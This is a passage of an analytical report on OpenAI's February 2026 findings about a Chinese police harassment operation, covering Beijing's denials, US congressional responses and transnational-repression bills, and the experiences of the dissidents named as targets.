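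The Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman could not have investigated all this in a day, and the ministry does not run the police. But the Chinese government had months to follow up and has announced no inquiry, though it is far better placed than OpenAI to find out whether a provincial police force employs 300 people on such work.

### The case against American accusers

In other disputes, Chinese officials and state media have made stronger arguments than Mao did in February. Applied to this case, those arguments would be that an American company with commercial and political interests in the rivalry with China has accused a person it will not name, that outsiders cannot inspect most of its evidence, and that the United States runs covert influence operations of its own. No Chinese official seems to have made this whole argument against the February report.

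Mao came closest to the first part a few days later, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, which the ministry posted on 3 March 2026. A Chinese reporter had asked about talks between the Pentagon and leading AI companies, reportedly about tools that would search China's power grids and other sensitive networks for flaws. Mao said that the US government asks major technology companies "to directly serve US geopolitical, political and military targets".

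That claim had fresh support, because Washington was pressing an AI company to serve its military aims. In the week of OpenAI's report, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until Friday to loosen the safeguards on its AI model or risk losing a Pentagon contract, according to Lyngaas. But Savov noted that Anthropic was resisting, and government pressure on one company does not show that another company's findings are false.

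In its June report, OpenAI describes its mission as building "democratic AI" and says that this requires disrupting attempts by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" to misuse AI. Chinese officials already regard American complaints about their AI industry as politically motivated. When US officials threatened sanctions over distillation (training one model on another's outputs), the Chinese Commerce Ministry said in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate* that Washington punished Chinese companies on "fabricated grounds".

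Some critics outside China share part of this suspicion. *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, a Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter article about OpenAI's June 2025 report, objected that an NPR story on the findings had no sources except an OpenAI employee and the company's own reports. It argued that such coverage let OpenAI pose as "the good guy" against China. Many of the first stories about the February report have the same weakness, because their reporters relied on OpenAI's document and Ben Nimmo's briefing.

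The charge of American double standards rests on firmer evidence. In June 2024 a Reuters investigation, *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic*, revealed that the American military had used fake social media accounts to discredit Chinese Covid-19 vaccines and other aid. The campaign began in the Philippines, where the accounts impersonated Filipinos, and spread to other developing countries. In a follow-up, *China accuses U.S. of 'smear' campaign during pandemic*, Reuters said it had identified at least 300 accounts and described the campaign as payback for Beijing's efforts to blame Washington for the pandemic. Trump's defense secretary approved the campaign during Trump's first term, and the Biden administration ended it soon after taking office, as Scientific American recounted in *The Pentagon's Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health and Tarnished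 U.S. Credibility*.

Lin Jian responded that the United States had "persistently manipulated social media to spread disinformation", the state broadcaster CGTN (2024) reported. The Chinese embassy in Manila accused the American military of "hypocrisy, malign intention and double standards", according to *China accuses U.S. of 'malign intention' to discredit its COVID vaccines*, an article on the Philippine news site Interaksyon.

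The American campaign resembles the plan against Takaichi in that both involved foreigners posing as local people to influence a country's public. It may also have done more harm, because it discouraged vaccination during a pandemic. But it was not transnational repression, since it aimed to sway foreigners rather than silence critics living abroad. Any American hypocrisy about influence operations would not make OpenAI's account of a Chinese one untrue.

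Beijing applied different standards of evidence to Reuters and OpenAI, both private foreign companies. Reuters relied partly on an unnamed military officer, but three days after it published, Lin Jian treated its findings as further proof of facts that had been shown "time and again". When OpenAI published findings about China, Mao saw no basis for them.

Chinese state media have extended the charge to AI. In September 2025 the Xinhua Institute, a think tank affiliated with the state news agency, accused the United States of exploiting AI to "manipulate the flow of information", as Xinhua (2025) reported. The institute called this "cognitive warfare", a term Japanese politicians also use. Organisers gave copies of the institute's study to more than 500 guests from 110 countries at a media forum in southwestern China, according to Lingua Sinica's *Cognitive Warfare 101*.

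As evidence, the study cited the Trump administration's dismantling of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and of the agency that oversees broadcasters such as Voice of America. Both agencies worked largely in the open, so they are a weaker comparison with fake accounts than the Pentagon's vaccine campaign. *Decoding Beijing's 'Colonization of the Mind' Narrative*, an analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, concluded that Beijing's messages on the subject were so consistent that American reassurances would not change its assumptions about US intentions.

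OpenAI has done little to answer the charge of double standards. In October 2025, CNN asked whether the company knew of American military or intelligence agencies using ChatGPT for hacking operations. OpenAI did not answer directly and referred CNN to its policy of using AI in support of democracy. Outsiders also do not know whether OpenAI would publish the case if it found an American agency using ChatGPT to spread propaganda through fake accounts.

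## The response in Washington

Two of the banned user's claims directly concerned the United States. The user said that Chinese operators had posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident, and that others had forged papers from a county court and sent them to a social media platform. A House committee said it was reviewing OpenAI's findings, and a former Pentagon official discussed them with CNN. A bill on transnational repression had already been before Congress for seven months when the report came out. Two senators introduced another in July 2026, but Senate staff linked it to a new Chinese law.

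### Immigration officials and a county court

OpenAI devoted one sentence to the impersonation. According to the user, operators once posed as immigration officials and warned a dissident that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. OpenAI described the dissident only as "apparently based in the United States". It gave no date and did not say whether the operators had visited, telephoned or written. The method would matter to American investigators because a visit would mean that somebody working for the Chinese police was in the United States and perhaps within reach of arrest, whereas the operators could have sent an email from China.

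Such a warning might work because many exiles depend on a visa or an asylum claim, and they may not be able to tell whether someone who claims to speak for the immigration authorities really does. American law protects criticism of a foreign government, but a recent arrival from China may not feel sure of that.

The evidence for the forgery is more indirect, because it comes from a user quoting a Chinese security official. The official said that operators had forged documents from a US county court and presented them to a platform, hoping to get material taken down. OpenAI did not identify the platform or the county. The official also said that the operators had not completed the attempt, but that it showed potential. If the account is true, the idea was clever, because platforms do remove material in response to court orders, and a convincing forgery might succeed where false abuse reports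 had failed.

These qualifications appear near the end of OpenAI's account. Its opening summary lists "forging documents and impersonating US officials" among the operation's tactics, without saying that the user was the only source for both. In the CNN story, Lyngaas attributed the two claims to the user but left out the official's remark that the forgery attempt was incomplete. NTD's *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help* (2026) presented "forged legal threats" as part of the campaign and reported that the user had described creating the documents, when the user had only quoted someone else about them.

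OpenAI could check several of the user's other claims by searching the internet for matching posts. A private warning and a document sent to a platform's legal department leave no such public trace, but the dissident or the platform could confirm what happened, and the FBI could ask them. OpenAI does not say in its account of the case whether it passed either claim to the American authorities.

### The first reactions

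The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigates Beijing's activities and recommends policy to Congress. Its members said in a post on X that they were reviewing OpenAI's findings and would continue to investigate threats to dissidents and American institutions, NTD reported on 27 February. As NTD described it, the post committed the committee to very little. NTD, a New York broadcaster founded by practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, paraphrased the post without quoting it, and no other outlet seems to have reported it, so the exact wording is uncertain.

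On 12 February, less than two weeks before the report, OpenAI had already released a memo to the committee alleging that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had stolen its intellectual property to train rival models. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Beijing, describes the memo in its brief *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). Members of the committee thus had two sets of OpenAI's allegations about China in front of them that month, one about harm to the company's own business and the other about harm to exiles and a foreign politician.

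Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technologies at the Pentagon and now teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNN that the report showed China "actively employing AI tools to enhance information operations". He treated the case as part of the US-China contest over AI, which he said also involved how the Chinese government ran "the day-to-day of their surveillance and information apparatus".

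Horowitz's remark about day-to-day work fits the evidence well, since the banned user mostly wanted help with routine paperwork. The claim about information operations is harder to assess, because most of the evidence that the operators used AI in them comes from the user's unconfirmed reports. Horowitz did not discuss the impersonation or the forged court papers in the comments CNN printed.

Neither CNN nor NTD quoted a serving member of the executive branch. At least two departments would have had reason to take an interest. The Department of Homeland Security runs the immigration agencies whose officers the operators allegedly impersonated, and the Justice Department charged Chinese police officers in 2023 with harassing dissidents in the United States.

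### A formal statement on the June report

The select committee's chairman, Republican congressman John Moolenaar, responded more formally to OpenAI's next findings about China. He issued a statement under his own name on 10 June 2026, the day OpenAI published its report on Chinese campaigns about American technology policy.

Moolenaar (2026), of the House Select Committee on China, acknowledged OpenAI's conclusion that the campaigns had received "no authentic engagement". He said Americans had legitimate questions about data centers and deserved answers. He accused the Chinese Communist Party of exploiting America's openness to divide its people, through English-language state media articles and "more disguised methods". He promised the committee would keep investigating possible Chinese influence on the data center debate.

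No similar statement from Moolenaar on the February report has been found. If the banned user's claims were true, people posing as federal officers threatened a U.S. resident in the February case, which made it much more serious for people in the United States than the June campaigns, whose posts almost nobody read. Moolenaar's statement also did not mention the dissidents, although one of the people the banned user had written about was a target again in the June report.

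Domestic politics probably explains much of the difference. Communities across the country were arguing about data centers, so the chairman had an American audience for a statement about them. The June evidence was also easier for a politician to use. OpenAI could say from its own records that the banned accounts had generated the comments and images, whereas in February the most alarming claims depended on what an unnamed user had said.

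The committee's later work on Chinese AI concentrated on the models themselves. In November 2026 it published a joint report with the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on American businesses' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen compared these models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, which small rural carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, until Congress had to pay to deal with it. The report found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities "extracted from American models", a complaint similar to the one in OpenAI's memo about DeepSeek. It also found that much of the American use of Chinese models is hard to track, though better tracking inside American companies would not reveal how Chinese police use the same models.

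### Two bills on transnational repression

US law does not explicitly define transnational repression. Government departments use their own working definitions, and prosecutors charge people with other offenses, such as acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government. Both main bills before Congress would add a definition, but for different purposes.

| | Transnational Repression Policy Act | Stop Transnational Repression Act |
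|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 29 July 2025 in the Senate; 1 August 2025 in the House | 14 July 2026 in the Senate |
| Sponsors | Senators Jeff Merkley and Dan Sullivan; Representatives Chris Smith and James McGovern | Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis |
| Main purpose | National strategy, training for officials, outreach to targeted communities | Longer prison sentences, central oversight of cases |
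| Provisions on AI | None | A strategy, and coverage in annual reports |
| Last recorded stage | In committee in both chambers | In the Senate Judiciary Committee |

Each bill has support from both parties. Merkley, McGovern and Schiff are Democrats, and Sullivan, Smith and Curtis are Republicans.

#### The older bill

The U.S. Senate's *Transnational Repression Policy Act* (2025) defines transnational repression as tactics that a foreign government, or its agents or proxies, uses beyond its borders to "intimidate, silence, harass, coerce, or harm individuals". This definition would cover most of what the banned user described. The user claimed, for example, that operators had set up dozens of accounts imitating one dissident, so that people searching for the real account would find the fakes. These accounts would fit the definition even though they don't threaten anybody, because their purpose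 is to silence the dissident.

The bill would give the secretary of state 270 days to produce a strategy, but would not create a new crime. The strategy would have to consider whether Congress should criminalise gathering information on exiles for a foreign government that intends to harass them, and how wider legal powers might harm the civil liberties of the communities they are supposed to protect.

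The bill's training provisions are the most relevant to the impersonation claim. Staff of all three federal immigration agencies, the FBI and local police would learn to recognise transnational repression. Congressional caseworkers, who help constituents deal with federal agencies, would also receive annual training. A dissident who received a suspicious warning from an "immigration official" might well turn to one of these people, and the training would make that person more likely to understand what had happened. The bill does not mention AI, although the training would cover digital surveillance and "other cyber tools".

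The companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Transnational Repression Policy Act* (2025), went to the Foreign Affairs and Judiciary committees. In May 2025, Senators Merkley, Sullivan and Curtis submitted a related measure, the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 226* (2025), which condemns China for transnational repression. The resolution came out of the Foreign Relations Committee in October, before OpenAI published anything about the banned user.

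On 16 March 2026, less than three weeks after the February report, a coalition of 35 signatories asked both foreign affairs committees to mark up the bill that spring, which means debating and amending it before a committee vote. They argued that without a common definition, government departments duplicated one another's work and struggled to cooperate. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Request to Mark Up the Transnational Repression Policy Act* (2026) lists the signatories, who included Freedom House, Human Rights in China, the World Uyghur Congress and Students for a Free Tibet.

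The letter did not cite OpenAI. Its examples were murder plots and threats against people in the United States, including an alleged plot directed by an Indian government employee. The signatories wanted Congress to see that the problem involved friendly governments as well as hostile ones, and OpenAI's findings about China would not have helped them make the point about friendly governments.

By June, the Senate bill was still with the Foreign Relations Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2525 (119th) Bill Overview*.

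#### The commission's report and hearing

The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, which Congress created to monitor human rights in the country, is the older bill's main backer. Sullivan and Smith chair the commission, and Merkley and McGovern are its ranking members. On 4 June 2026 it released a study of Chinese repression abroad, the first in a planned annual series.

The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Report on the PRC's Transnational Repression and Malign Influence in 2025* (2026) separates transnational repression from "malign influence" on foreign politicians and governments. The plan against Takaichi falls under malign influence and the warning to the dissident under transnational repression, although the same user wrote about both. According to its press release, *CECC Releases Report on the PRC's Long Arm of Repression Abroad* (2026), the commission counted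 eight tactics, including "AI-enabled sexual harassment", pressure on a critic's relatives, and "lawfare", the use of legal proceedings as a weapon. A forged court order would resemble lawfare because it invokes a court's authority, but it involves no actual proceedings.

Neither the commission's summary and key findings nor its press release mentions OpenAI. The study covers attempts reported during 2025, so it would not have included a disclosure from February 2026.

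The commission held a hearing on the same subject that week, focusing on what American states could do. Its hearing notice, *The PRC's Threats to Americans* (2026), lists four witnesses, none of whom represented a technology company: a legal adviser to Alaska's governor, a state senator from Nebraska, the lawyer Arthur Liu, and Anna Kwok of the Hong Kong Democracy Council.

In *Opening Statement of Co-Chair Christopher H. Smith*, Smith (2026) listed spyware, deepfakes and doxxing (publishing somebody's personal details to expose them to harassment) among Beijing's methods. He did not refer to OpenAI. He pointed out that a victim may first call the local police, and asked whether local officers would recognise the threat. His question is relevant to the impersonation claim, because a police officer who hears that immigration officials have warned someone about their political statements may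 assume that it is a federal matter.

#### The Curtis–Schiff bill

The newer bill, the U.S. Senate's *Stop TNR Act of 2026* (2026), would let a judge add up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000 to the sentence of anyone convicted of a federal offense who knowingly committed transnational repression in the course of it. The bill would also have the Justice Department's National Security Division oversee prosecutions and the FBI oversee investigations.

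Its definition has several parts, all of which prosecutors would need to establish:

- A foreign power, or its agent or proxy, must be responsible, and the activity must reach beyond that power's own territory.
- The activity must involve an effort to harass, coerce or threaten someone, an effort to stop someone exercising their constitutional rights by such means or to retaliate for it, or an extrajudicial killing. Attempts count as well.
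- The person must act for the foreign power or in its interests.
- The activity must take place at least partly in the United States, or else target a "United States person".

The last part is broad. Anyone physically in the United States at the time counts as a United States person, so an exile on a temporary visa would qualify. Using computers in the United States can also be enough to place the activity there, so harassment of a dissident in Europe might fall within the definition if it passed through an American platform's servers.

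The impersonation would be a fairly clear case, because pretending to be a federal officer is already a federal crime and the apparent aim was to frighten someone out of speaking. The forged county-court papers would be harder. The extra sentence applies only on top of a federal conviction, so prosecutors would first need a federal charge that fitted the forgery. The campaign against Takaichi probably falls outside the definition, since it was mainly meant to change Japanese voters' opinions of her.

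A proxy must have actual knowledge that a foreign power is directing or controlling the work. This protects people the operators deceive. Japan's proposal for foreign-agent registration raises the same concern.

As with registration in Japan, longer sentences would mainly affect people inside the country who carry out tasks for Chinese officials.

The section on AI deals with its use by perpetrators, although the title, "Using artificial intelligence to further investigations of transnational repression", suggests use by investigators. The section would require the head of the National Security Division to develop a government-wide strategy against repression carried out with AI, including "outreach to technology companies" that build AI or integrate it into their products. The division would also run a public education campaign. A separate section would require annual public reports on transnational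 repression, including how perpetrators use AI.

These provisions are more closely related to the work of OpenAI's investigators than anything else in either bill. They would give the company a designated part of the government to talk to, but would not require it to share anything. The bill sets deadlines for the annual reports and a review of possible sanctions, but not for the AI strategy.

PolicySoup's *S. 4967 (119th) Full Analysis* records the newer bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee, and the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Stop Transnational Repression Act of 2026 (S.4967)* lists it as pending in the Senate.

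### What moved Congress

Senate staff told Reuters that China's ethnic unity law was a direct factor in the Curtis–Schiff bill (Martina, 2026, *Lawmakers seek to counter China, Iran repression tactics on US soil*). The law took effect on 1 July, two weeks before the senators introduced their bill, and sets out what Beijing regards as its right to pursue certain critics abroad. The announcement from the Office of Senator John Curtis also cited the law as background, along with Iranian attempts to kidnap and kill journalists. Neither the announcement nor the bill mentions OpenAI.

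The copy of the bill on Schiff's website is dated 14 May, so its drafters were at work within three months of the February report. They could have had OpenAI's findings in mind when they wrote the section on AI. But by then there were many other reasons to include one, and nothing in the sponsors' public explanations suggests that OpenAI's report influenced them.

The Chinese embassy's response to the bill was firmer than Mao Ning's remarks in February. Embassy spokesperson Liu Chang told Reuters that the concept of transnational repression was "completely fabricated" and that China "fully respects the law enforcement sovereignty of other countries". Liu thus denied in general terms that Chinese police operate abroad without permission, which Mao had not done in her quoted answers.

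Supporters of both bills relied heavily on figures from Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights. It attributes 319 incidents since 2014 to China, more than to any other country. But Freedom House counts direct, physical incidents, such as assaults and abductions, so most of what the banned user described would not be included. Fake obituaries, false abuse reports and floods of hostile replies can harm victims without physical contact, and OpenAI's findings could have helped Congress see how much the physical count leaves out.

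One document from Washington does use the findings. In a May 2026 working draft, the National Endowment for Democracy (2026), a foundation that Congress funds to support democracy abroad, cited the ChatGPT account as evidence that technology had removed geographic limits on Beijing's intimidation. The draft also said that such work had historically been labor-intensive. OpenAI's case supports the point about geography, but it supports the point about labor less clearly, since the user claimed 300 operators in a single province. The draft also said the account was "used to plan" the operations. The user tried to do that in Takaichi's case, but ChatGPT refused to help.

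Criminal cases seem to have had a more visible effect on legislators than OpenAI's report. In May 2026 a jury convicted a New York man of acting as an unregistered Chinese agent, after prosecutors alleged that he had run a secret police station in Manhattan. A House Foreign Affairs subcommittee then scheduled a hearing on Chinese and North Korean repression for 16 September. *Transnational Repression by China, North Korea Under Scrutiny* (2026), Legis1's preview of the hearing, mentioned overseas police stations.

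On 4 October the FBI arrested Wanying Zhang, a California estate agent. She is accused of travelling to Seattle with an accomplice, waiting outside the home of the Taiwanese president's son, and sending photographs of his family to a Chinese official. Two days later the commission called on Congress to pass the Transnational Repression Policy Act, according to Webindia123's *US lawmakers push bill against China-linked transnational repression* (2026), which relayed an Epoch Times report.

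An arrest gives legislators a named defendant, a sworn affidavit and eventually a trial at which the defense can challenge the evidence. OpenAI's report offered an anonymous user's account of an anonymous dissident. Even a member of Congress who believed it would have had trouble basing a speech on it, let alone a hearing with witnesses. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

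## The dissidents named in the report and what they said

OpenAI named seven of the banned user's targets besides Takaichi: five people, one pseudonymous X account and one human rights group. It did not name the dissident whom fake immigration officials allegedly warned. The best known of the seven is Li Ying, who runs the X account "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher" from Italy. He had described his harassment almost two years earlier, in far more detail than the February report does.

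### Li Ying and his followers

Li was a young painter in Milan when protests against pandemic lockdowns spread across China in November 2022. Many demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the White Paper movement its name. People in China sent Li photographs, videos and eyewitness reports, at times more than a dozen a second, and he posted them on Twitter, now X, which China blocks. BBC's *A cartoon cat has been vexing China’s censors*, a profile named after the drawing on his account, describes him working alone from a bedroom. His following grew from 170,000 to 780,000 during the protests. By August 2025 it had passed two million and harassment of him had increased, according to Asahi Shimbun GLOBE+'s *二度と中国には帰れない…インフルエンサー李老師が実名で語る「続ける覚悟」* (2025), an interview whose title begins "I can never return to China".

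Safeguard Defenders, which supports human rights defenders in Asia and is one of the seven targets, published Li's story in May 2024. Much of the story relies on accounts from Li, his parents and his followers. Safeguard Defenders said it had no financial ties to Li. The full text is in China Heritage's *Xi Jinping’s Empire of Tedium*, a series of writings on China under Xi.

On 28 November 2022, anonymous accounts published Li's identity for the first time. The same day, state security officers first visited his parents in Fuyang, a city in eastern China. Officials came back every day until mid-December, asking where he was and whether foreigners were paying him. They threatened to block his parents' pensions unless he deleted his account and came home. For a while after that, officials visited again each time he posted.

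The pressure soon reached Italy. In February 2023, Li applied to renew his passport through a Chinese association in Milan that also served as a contact point for the police of Wenzhou, another city in eastern China. As a precaution, he gave an old address. A few weeks later, a man who held posts in several Chinese community associations turned up there, hoping to discuss a "business opportunity" with him. Li got his new passport, but a month later an account that had already published his old address posted pictures of the passport, along with his signed application. Very few people should have had the form, so somebody who handled the paperwork had probably passed it on.

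In April 2023 his Chinese bank cards and payment apps stopped working. His bank told him that police from various parts of China had asked for his details more than 30 times.

Police also targeted Li's followers. By early 2024, over a hundred had told him that officers had contacted them. In one call, which Li shared with Safeguard Defenders, an officer politely advised someone to unfollow him or risk looking like a supporter. Li warned his followers on 25 February 2024, and about 200,000 unfollowed him within a couple of days.

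Li had avoided telling the whole story partly because he did not want to spread the fear that the authorities were trying to create, and the lost followers showed he had reason to worry. Publicity about OpenAI's findings carries a similar risk, because a reader in China who learns that hundreds of police staff may be watching accounts like Li's could reasonably decide to stop following them.

Li also told Safeguard Defenders that he woke up every morning to hundreds of replies from automated accounts. The replies started with insults and rumours about his parents, then progressed to pornographic drawings of them. As a test, he added Xi Jinping's name and picture to his posts. The attacks stopped, and the accounts began to praise him. The test was informal, but it suggests that software was choosing at least some of the replies, since a person would have noticed who had written the post.

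OpenAI had much less to report about him. It said the banned user had described efforts to harass his account, without saying what those efforts were, and that Chinese police had been linked to earlier campaigns against him. Its investigators found a small batch of accounts that appeared to impersonate him on Bluesky, a rival to X. They also found an X account that had insulted him in January 2025 and attacked Takaichi that November.

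The report added little about the harassment of Li, but more about who was responsible. Safeguard Defenders had pointed out in 2024 that many of the tactics used against him were hard to attribute to any single actor. The banned user wrote about harassing Li as part of a police programme, if OpenAI identified the person correctly.

### The statement on Li's behalf

An unsigned text, *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on a website that seems to mirror Li's channel. His team may well have written it, but this is unconfirmed, and the text refers to "Teacher Li" in the third person. The statement said that OpenAI had confirmed what dissidents abroad "have experienced for years", and that the people behind the harassment were "not an ordinary hacker group or spontaneous online mob".

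The statement makes the findings sound firmer than they are. It applies the user's figures for operators, fake accounts and foreign platforms to a single province. According to OpenAI, the user gave only the number of operators for that province, and the other two figures described the "special operations" in general. The statement also presents the user's figures as documented facts.

Their claims about AI were weaker. The statement said dissidents had for years experienced the Communist Party "using AI to carry out cyberattacks and online harassment". But most of what Li described in 2024 required only police officers, telephones and a list of names. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models the banned user mentioned, came out in January 2025, more than two years after officers first visited Li's parents. AI may have made the online abuse easier since then, but it does not explain how the abuse began,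 and the dissidents' case against the Chinese police does not depend on it.

Chinese-language media abroad drew a similar unsupported conclusion. Chinascope's *OpenAI Report Raises Concerns Over Alleged Chinese Overseas Intimidation Campaign* summarizes coverage in the Epoch Times, a newspaper founded by Falun Gong practitioners. It lists false death reports among the material that operators made with AI tools. OpenAI described a fake obituary but did not say that anyone used AI to write it.

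### Italy's expulsion orders

On 5 March 2026, eight days after OpenAI published its report, Italy's Interior Ministry ordered the expulsion of eight Chinese nationals. The newspaper Il Foglio broke the story two days later, according to Decode39's *Italy moves against 8 Chinese nationals tied to targeting activist Teacher Li*. ICIJ (2026), a network of investigative journalists, reported that Italian officials had concluded the eight were trying to locate critics of the Chinese government to intimidate and harass them.

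The orders followed years of investigations into the surveillance and harassment of Li, according to Safeguard Defenders' *Italy expels 8 Chinese on national security grounds*. AsiaNews (2026) reported that Italian prosecutors had documented a network of unofficial Chinese police stations in the country. There is no sign that OpenAI's findings influenced the orders, and eight days would have left little time for that.

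Li's team announced that Italy had "deported eight Chinese nationals" who had helped Chinese police repress him. In fact, Italy deported three at once. Four had already left, and the eighth, a woman, was in detention awaiting a decision on her asylum application. Li thanked the Italian government and said that he, his team and their families had endured "prolonged transnational repression".

Laura Harth of Safeguard Defenders told ICIJ that Italy had never ordered an expulsion specifically for transnational repression. She said she was "pleasantly surprised that we finally see action". Li had been reporting suspicious approaches in Italy since late 2022.

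The expulsions probably did more for Li's safety than OpenAI's ban did. They removed people whom the authorities suspected of looking for him in the country where he lives. OpenAI closed one account, whose user was probably in China and described having colleagues who used other AI models. However, a ministry can expel someone on national security grounds without meeting a criminal court's standard of proof, so the orders don't prove what each of the eight did.

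### The request for insults in June

The June 2026 report again identified Li as a target. One of the two groups OpenAI banned had asked ChatGPT for publicly available information about him and for short, insulting comments to post at his team's X account. The models refused to write "inflammatory or personal attacks" on him. OpenAI did not say whether the models provided the information.

The people behind this request probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. If OpenAI is right about that and about the banned user, both police staff and commercial contractors have worked on campaigns against Li, so closing one account or office would not end the campaigns.

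The same group tried to harass the political commentators Lu Yiheng and Xu Chi and the X account @SydneyDaddy1. But its operators also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and asked ChatGPT for messages that would encourage a former Chinese police officer living there to talk about American policy failures. OpenAI thought this tactic was new. The former officer had an audience among Chinese people abroad, and the operators wanted to change what he talked about rather than silence him.

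ChatGPT did not refuse every request of this kind. The other group banned in June also used it to generate large batches of Chinese-language text, some of it meant to harass dissidents, whom OpenAI did not name. Even if ChatGPT refused consistently, this would give Li limited protection, because anyone can write a one-line insult without a language model.

### Jie Lijian's fake death

The banned user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, an activist living abroad, and claimed that operators had posted them online in bulk. Rumours of his death did spread on the Chinese internet in August 2023, and Voice of America's Chinese service reported on them that October. OpenAI's investigators also found an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee", created in July 2023 and used to post an obituary on 24 August. OpenAI said that the account closely matched the user's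 story but that it could not directly attribute the account to any particular operation.

Friends and relatives in China who see a false death notice may have no safe way to contact the exile, and supporters who believe it will stop looking for his posts. The notice about Jie did not end his activism. A few months later, his X account carried an open letter from 262 people about Niu Tengyu, a man serving 14 years in prison for allegedly posting a photograph of Xi Jinping's daughter. They demanded Niu's release after his mother reported signs of brain damage, according to Radio Free Asia's *Calls grow for release of man ‘tortured’ for doxxing Xi’s daughter*.

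Jie does not appear to have commented publicly on OpenAI's findings.

### Hui Bo's restricted account

The campaign against Hui Bo relied on X's rules. Hui posts there as @huikezhen and had 11,055 followers when OpenAI checked in November 2025. According to the banned user, operators posted abuse under Hui's tweets until he argued back, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies, hoping that X's automated systems would penalise him. The user claimed that X had restricted Hui's account as a result.

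On 29 November 2025, X showed a warning screen in front of Hui's profile, but visitors could click through it and he was still posting. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had filed the complaints, and X could have restricted the account for other reasons.

The dozens of lookalike accounts that the user described were copies of Hui's. When investigators searched X for his name, the top results included many fake accounts with his name and profile picture. Some displayed an email address and a telephone number that were not on his own profile. If those contact details were his, the fake accounts were exposing his personal information as well as diverting his readers.

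A writer with a small audience is especially vulnerable to impersonation. Someone looking for Li can pick out the account with two million followers, but Hui's real account is much harder to tell from a copy. Targets also face an awkward choice, because publicly warning people about fake accounts draws attention to those accounts.

Sasha Baker of OpenAI called this kind of activity "the weaponization of platform governance" in the company's newsletter. If X ignores mass complaints, it will miss some real abuse, but if it acts on them automatically, a few hundred organised people can get almost anyone's account restricted. X would need to check who is complaining and whether the same people provoked the reply.

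The operators seem to have prepared for Hui to move to another platform. The user claimed they had created fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents before the dissidents could join. Investigators found five Bluesky accounts that appeared to impersonate Hui, all created on 5 December 2024.

### Cai Xia and Wang Dan

Investigators found a smaller batch of Bluesky accounts that appeared to impersonate Cai Xia, a former professor at the Central Party School, where the Communist Party trains its officials. She is a frequent target of the Spamouflage network. Her criticism is particularly unwelcome because the party cannot easily dismiss her as an outsider.

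Human Rights in China, an organisation based in New York, had already drawn attention to her case after an earlier OpenAI report, apparently the one from February 2025. Its *Beijing Exploits Western AI to Wage Global Information Warfare* named her as a dissident whom Chinese operatives had attacked with false stories written with the help of AI. The Bluesky accounts are a different tactic from these attacks on her existing reputation, because an impostor on a new platform can confuse readers before the real person has written anything there.

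Wang Dan was a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. He had already faced an accusation of sexual abuse before the campaign that the banned user described. According to the user, operators then invented claims that tied Wang and two other dissidents to the scandal. OpenAI searched for the three names together and found matching material on blogs, Reddit, YouTube, Tumblr, Behance and other sites. The material seems to have started appearing in mid-2023, and much of it was homophobic and pornographic.

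OpenAI did not say whether the original accusation against Wang was true, and the invented claims are not evidence either way. The accusation helped the operators because readers who had heard of it might assume that the new claims came from the same source. It also made the false claims harder to deny, because any of the three who answered them would have had to discuss the scandal, a discussion the other two had no reason to join.

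Wang does not seem to have responded in public to the February report either.

### A pro-Taiwan account and Safeguard Defenders

OpenAI's report describes the person behind the X account @xu96175836 only as a supporter of Taiwan. The banned user claimed that operators had used more than 50 fake accounts to target this person with hostile public comments, terrorist images sent by direct message and false complaints to X. The banned user once suggested that operators had supported some of their false complaints with AI-generated "screenshots", but OpenAI did not say which targets were involved.

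OpenAI could not see the private messages, which could have been the most distressing part for the recipient. The account was still active on 30 November 2025, as were Li's and Hui's. The banned user reported that some dissidents had posted less, lost followers or given up altogether. OpenAI said that such claims "should not be taken lightly", but none of the three people whose accounts it checked had given up.

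Safeguard Defenders was the only organisation among the seven. OpenAI did not describe what the user said operators had done to the group, but investigators found related abuse on X. Between 13 and 17 January 2025, one account replied nine times to a post in which Li quoted a study by the group. The replies insulted Li and the group and accused them of spying. One image labelled the group's research director, Dinah Gardner, a spy. Another mocked its founder, Peter Dahlin, a Swedish activist whom Chinese police arrested in Beijing in January 2016.

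This was clumsy work and probably changed almost no one's mind. But when the target is a small organisation, the aim may be to make its staff and the people who talk to them feel watched. Safeguard Defenders does not appear to have responded publicly to OpenAI's report, although it was campaigning publicly for Li at the time and commented on Italy's expulsion orders the following week.

OpenAI's list of names does not include the people who faced the most severe treatment in the status reports. Police in China arrested and interrogated one of them, a young woman, on suspicion of writing a pro-Taiwan tweet. In another case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed the posters and circulated the pictures as if they were authentic. Someone in the arrested woman's position could hardly comment on the report without risking another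 arrest, so the reactions to OpenAI's findings come from people with more freedom to speak, who mostly live abroad.

### What rights groups asked for

Before OpenAI published anything about the banned user, Safeguard Defenders had asked democratic governments to combine political, police and judicial action on behalf of people like Li, and to give them psychological and social support. If a campaign is meant to make someone afraid and suspicious, arresting a culprit several years later does not undo most of the harm. Support could help the target keep writing in the meantime.

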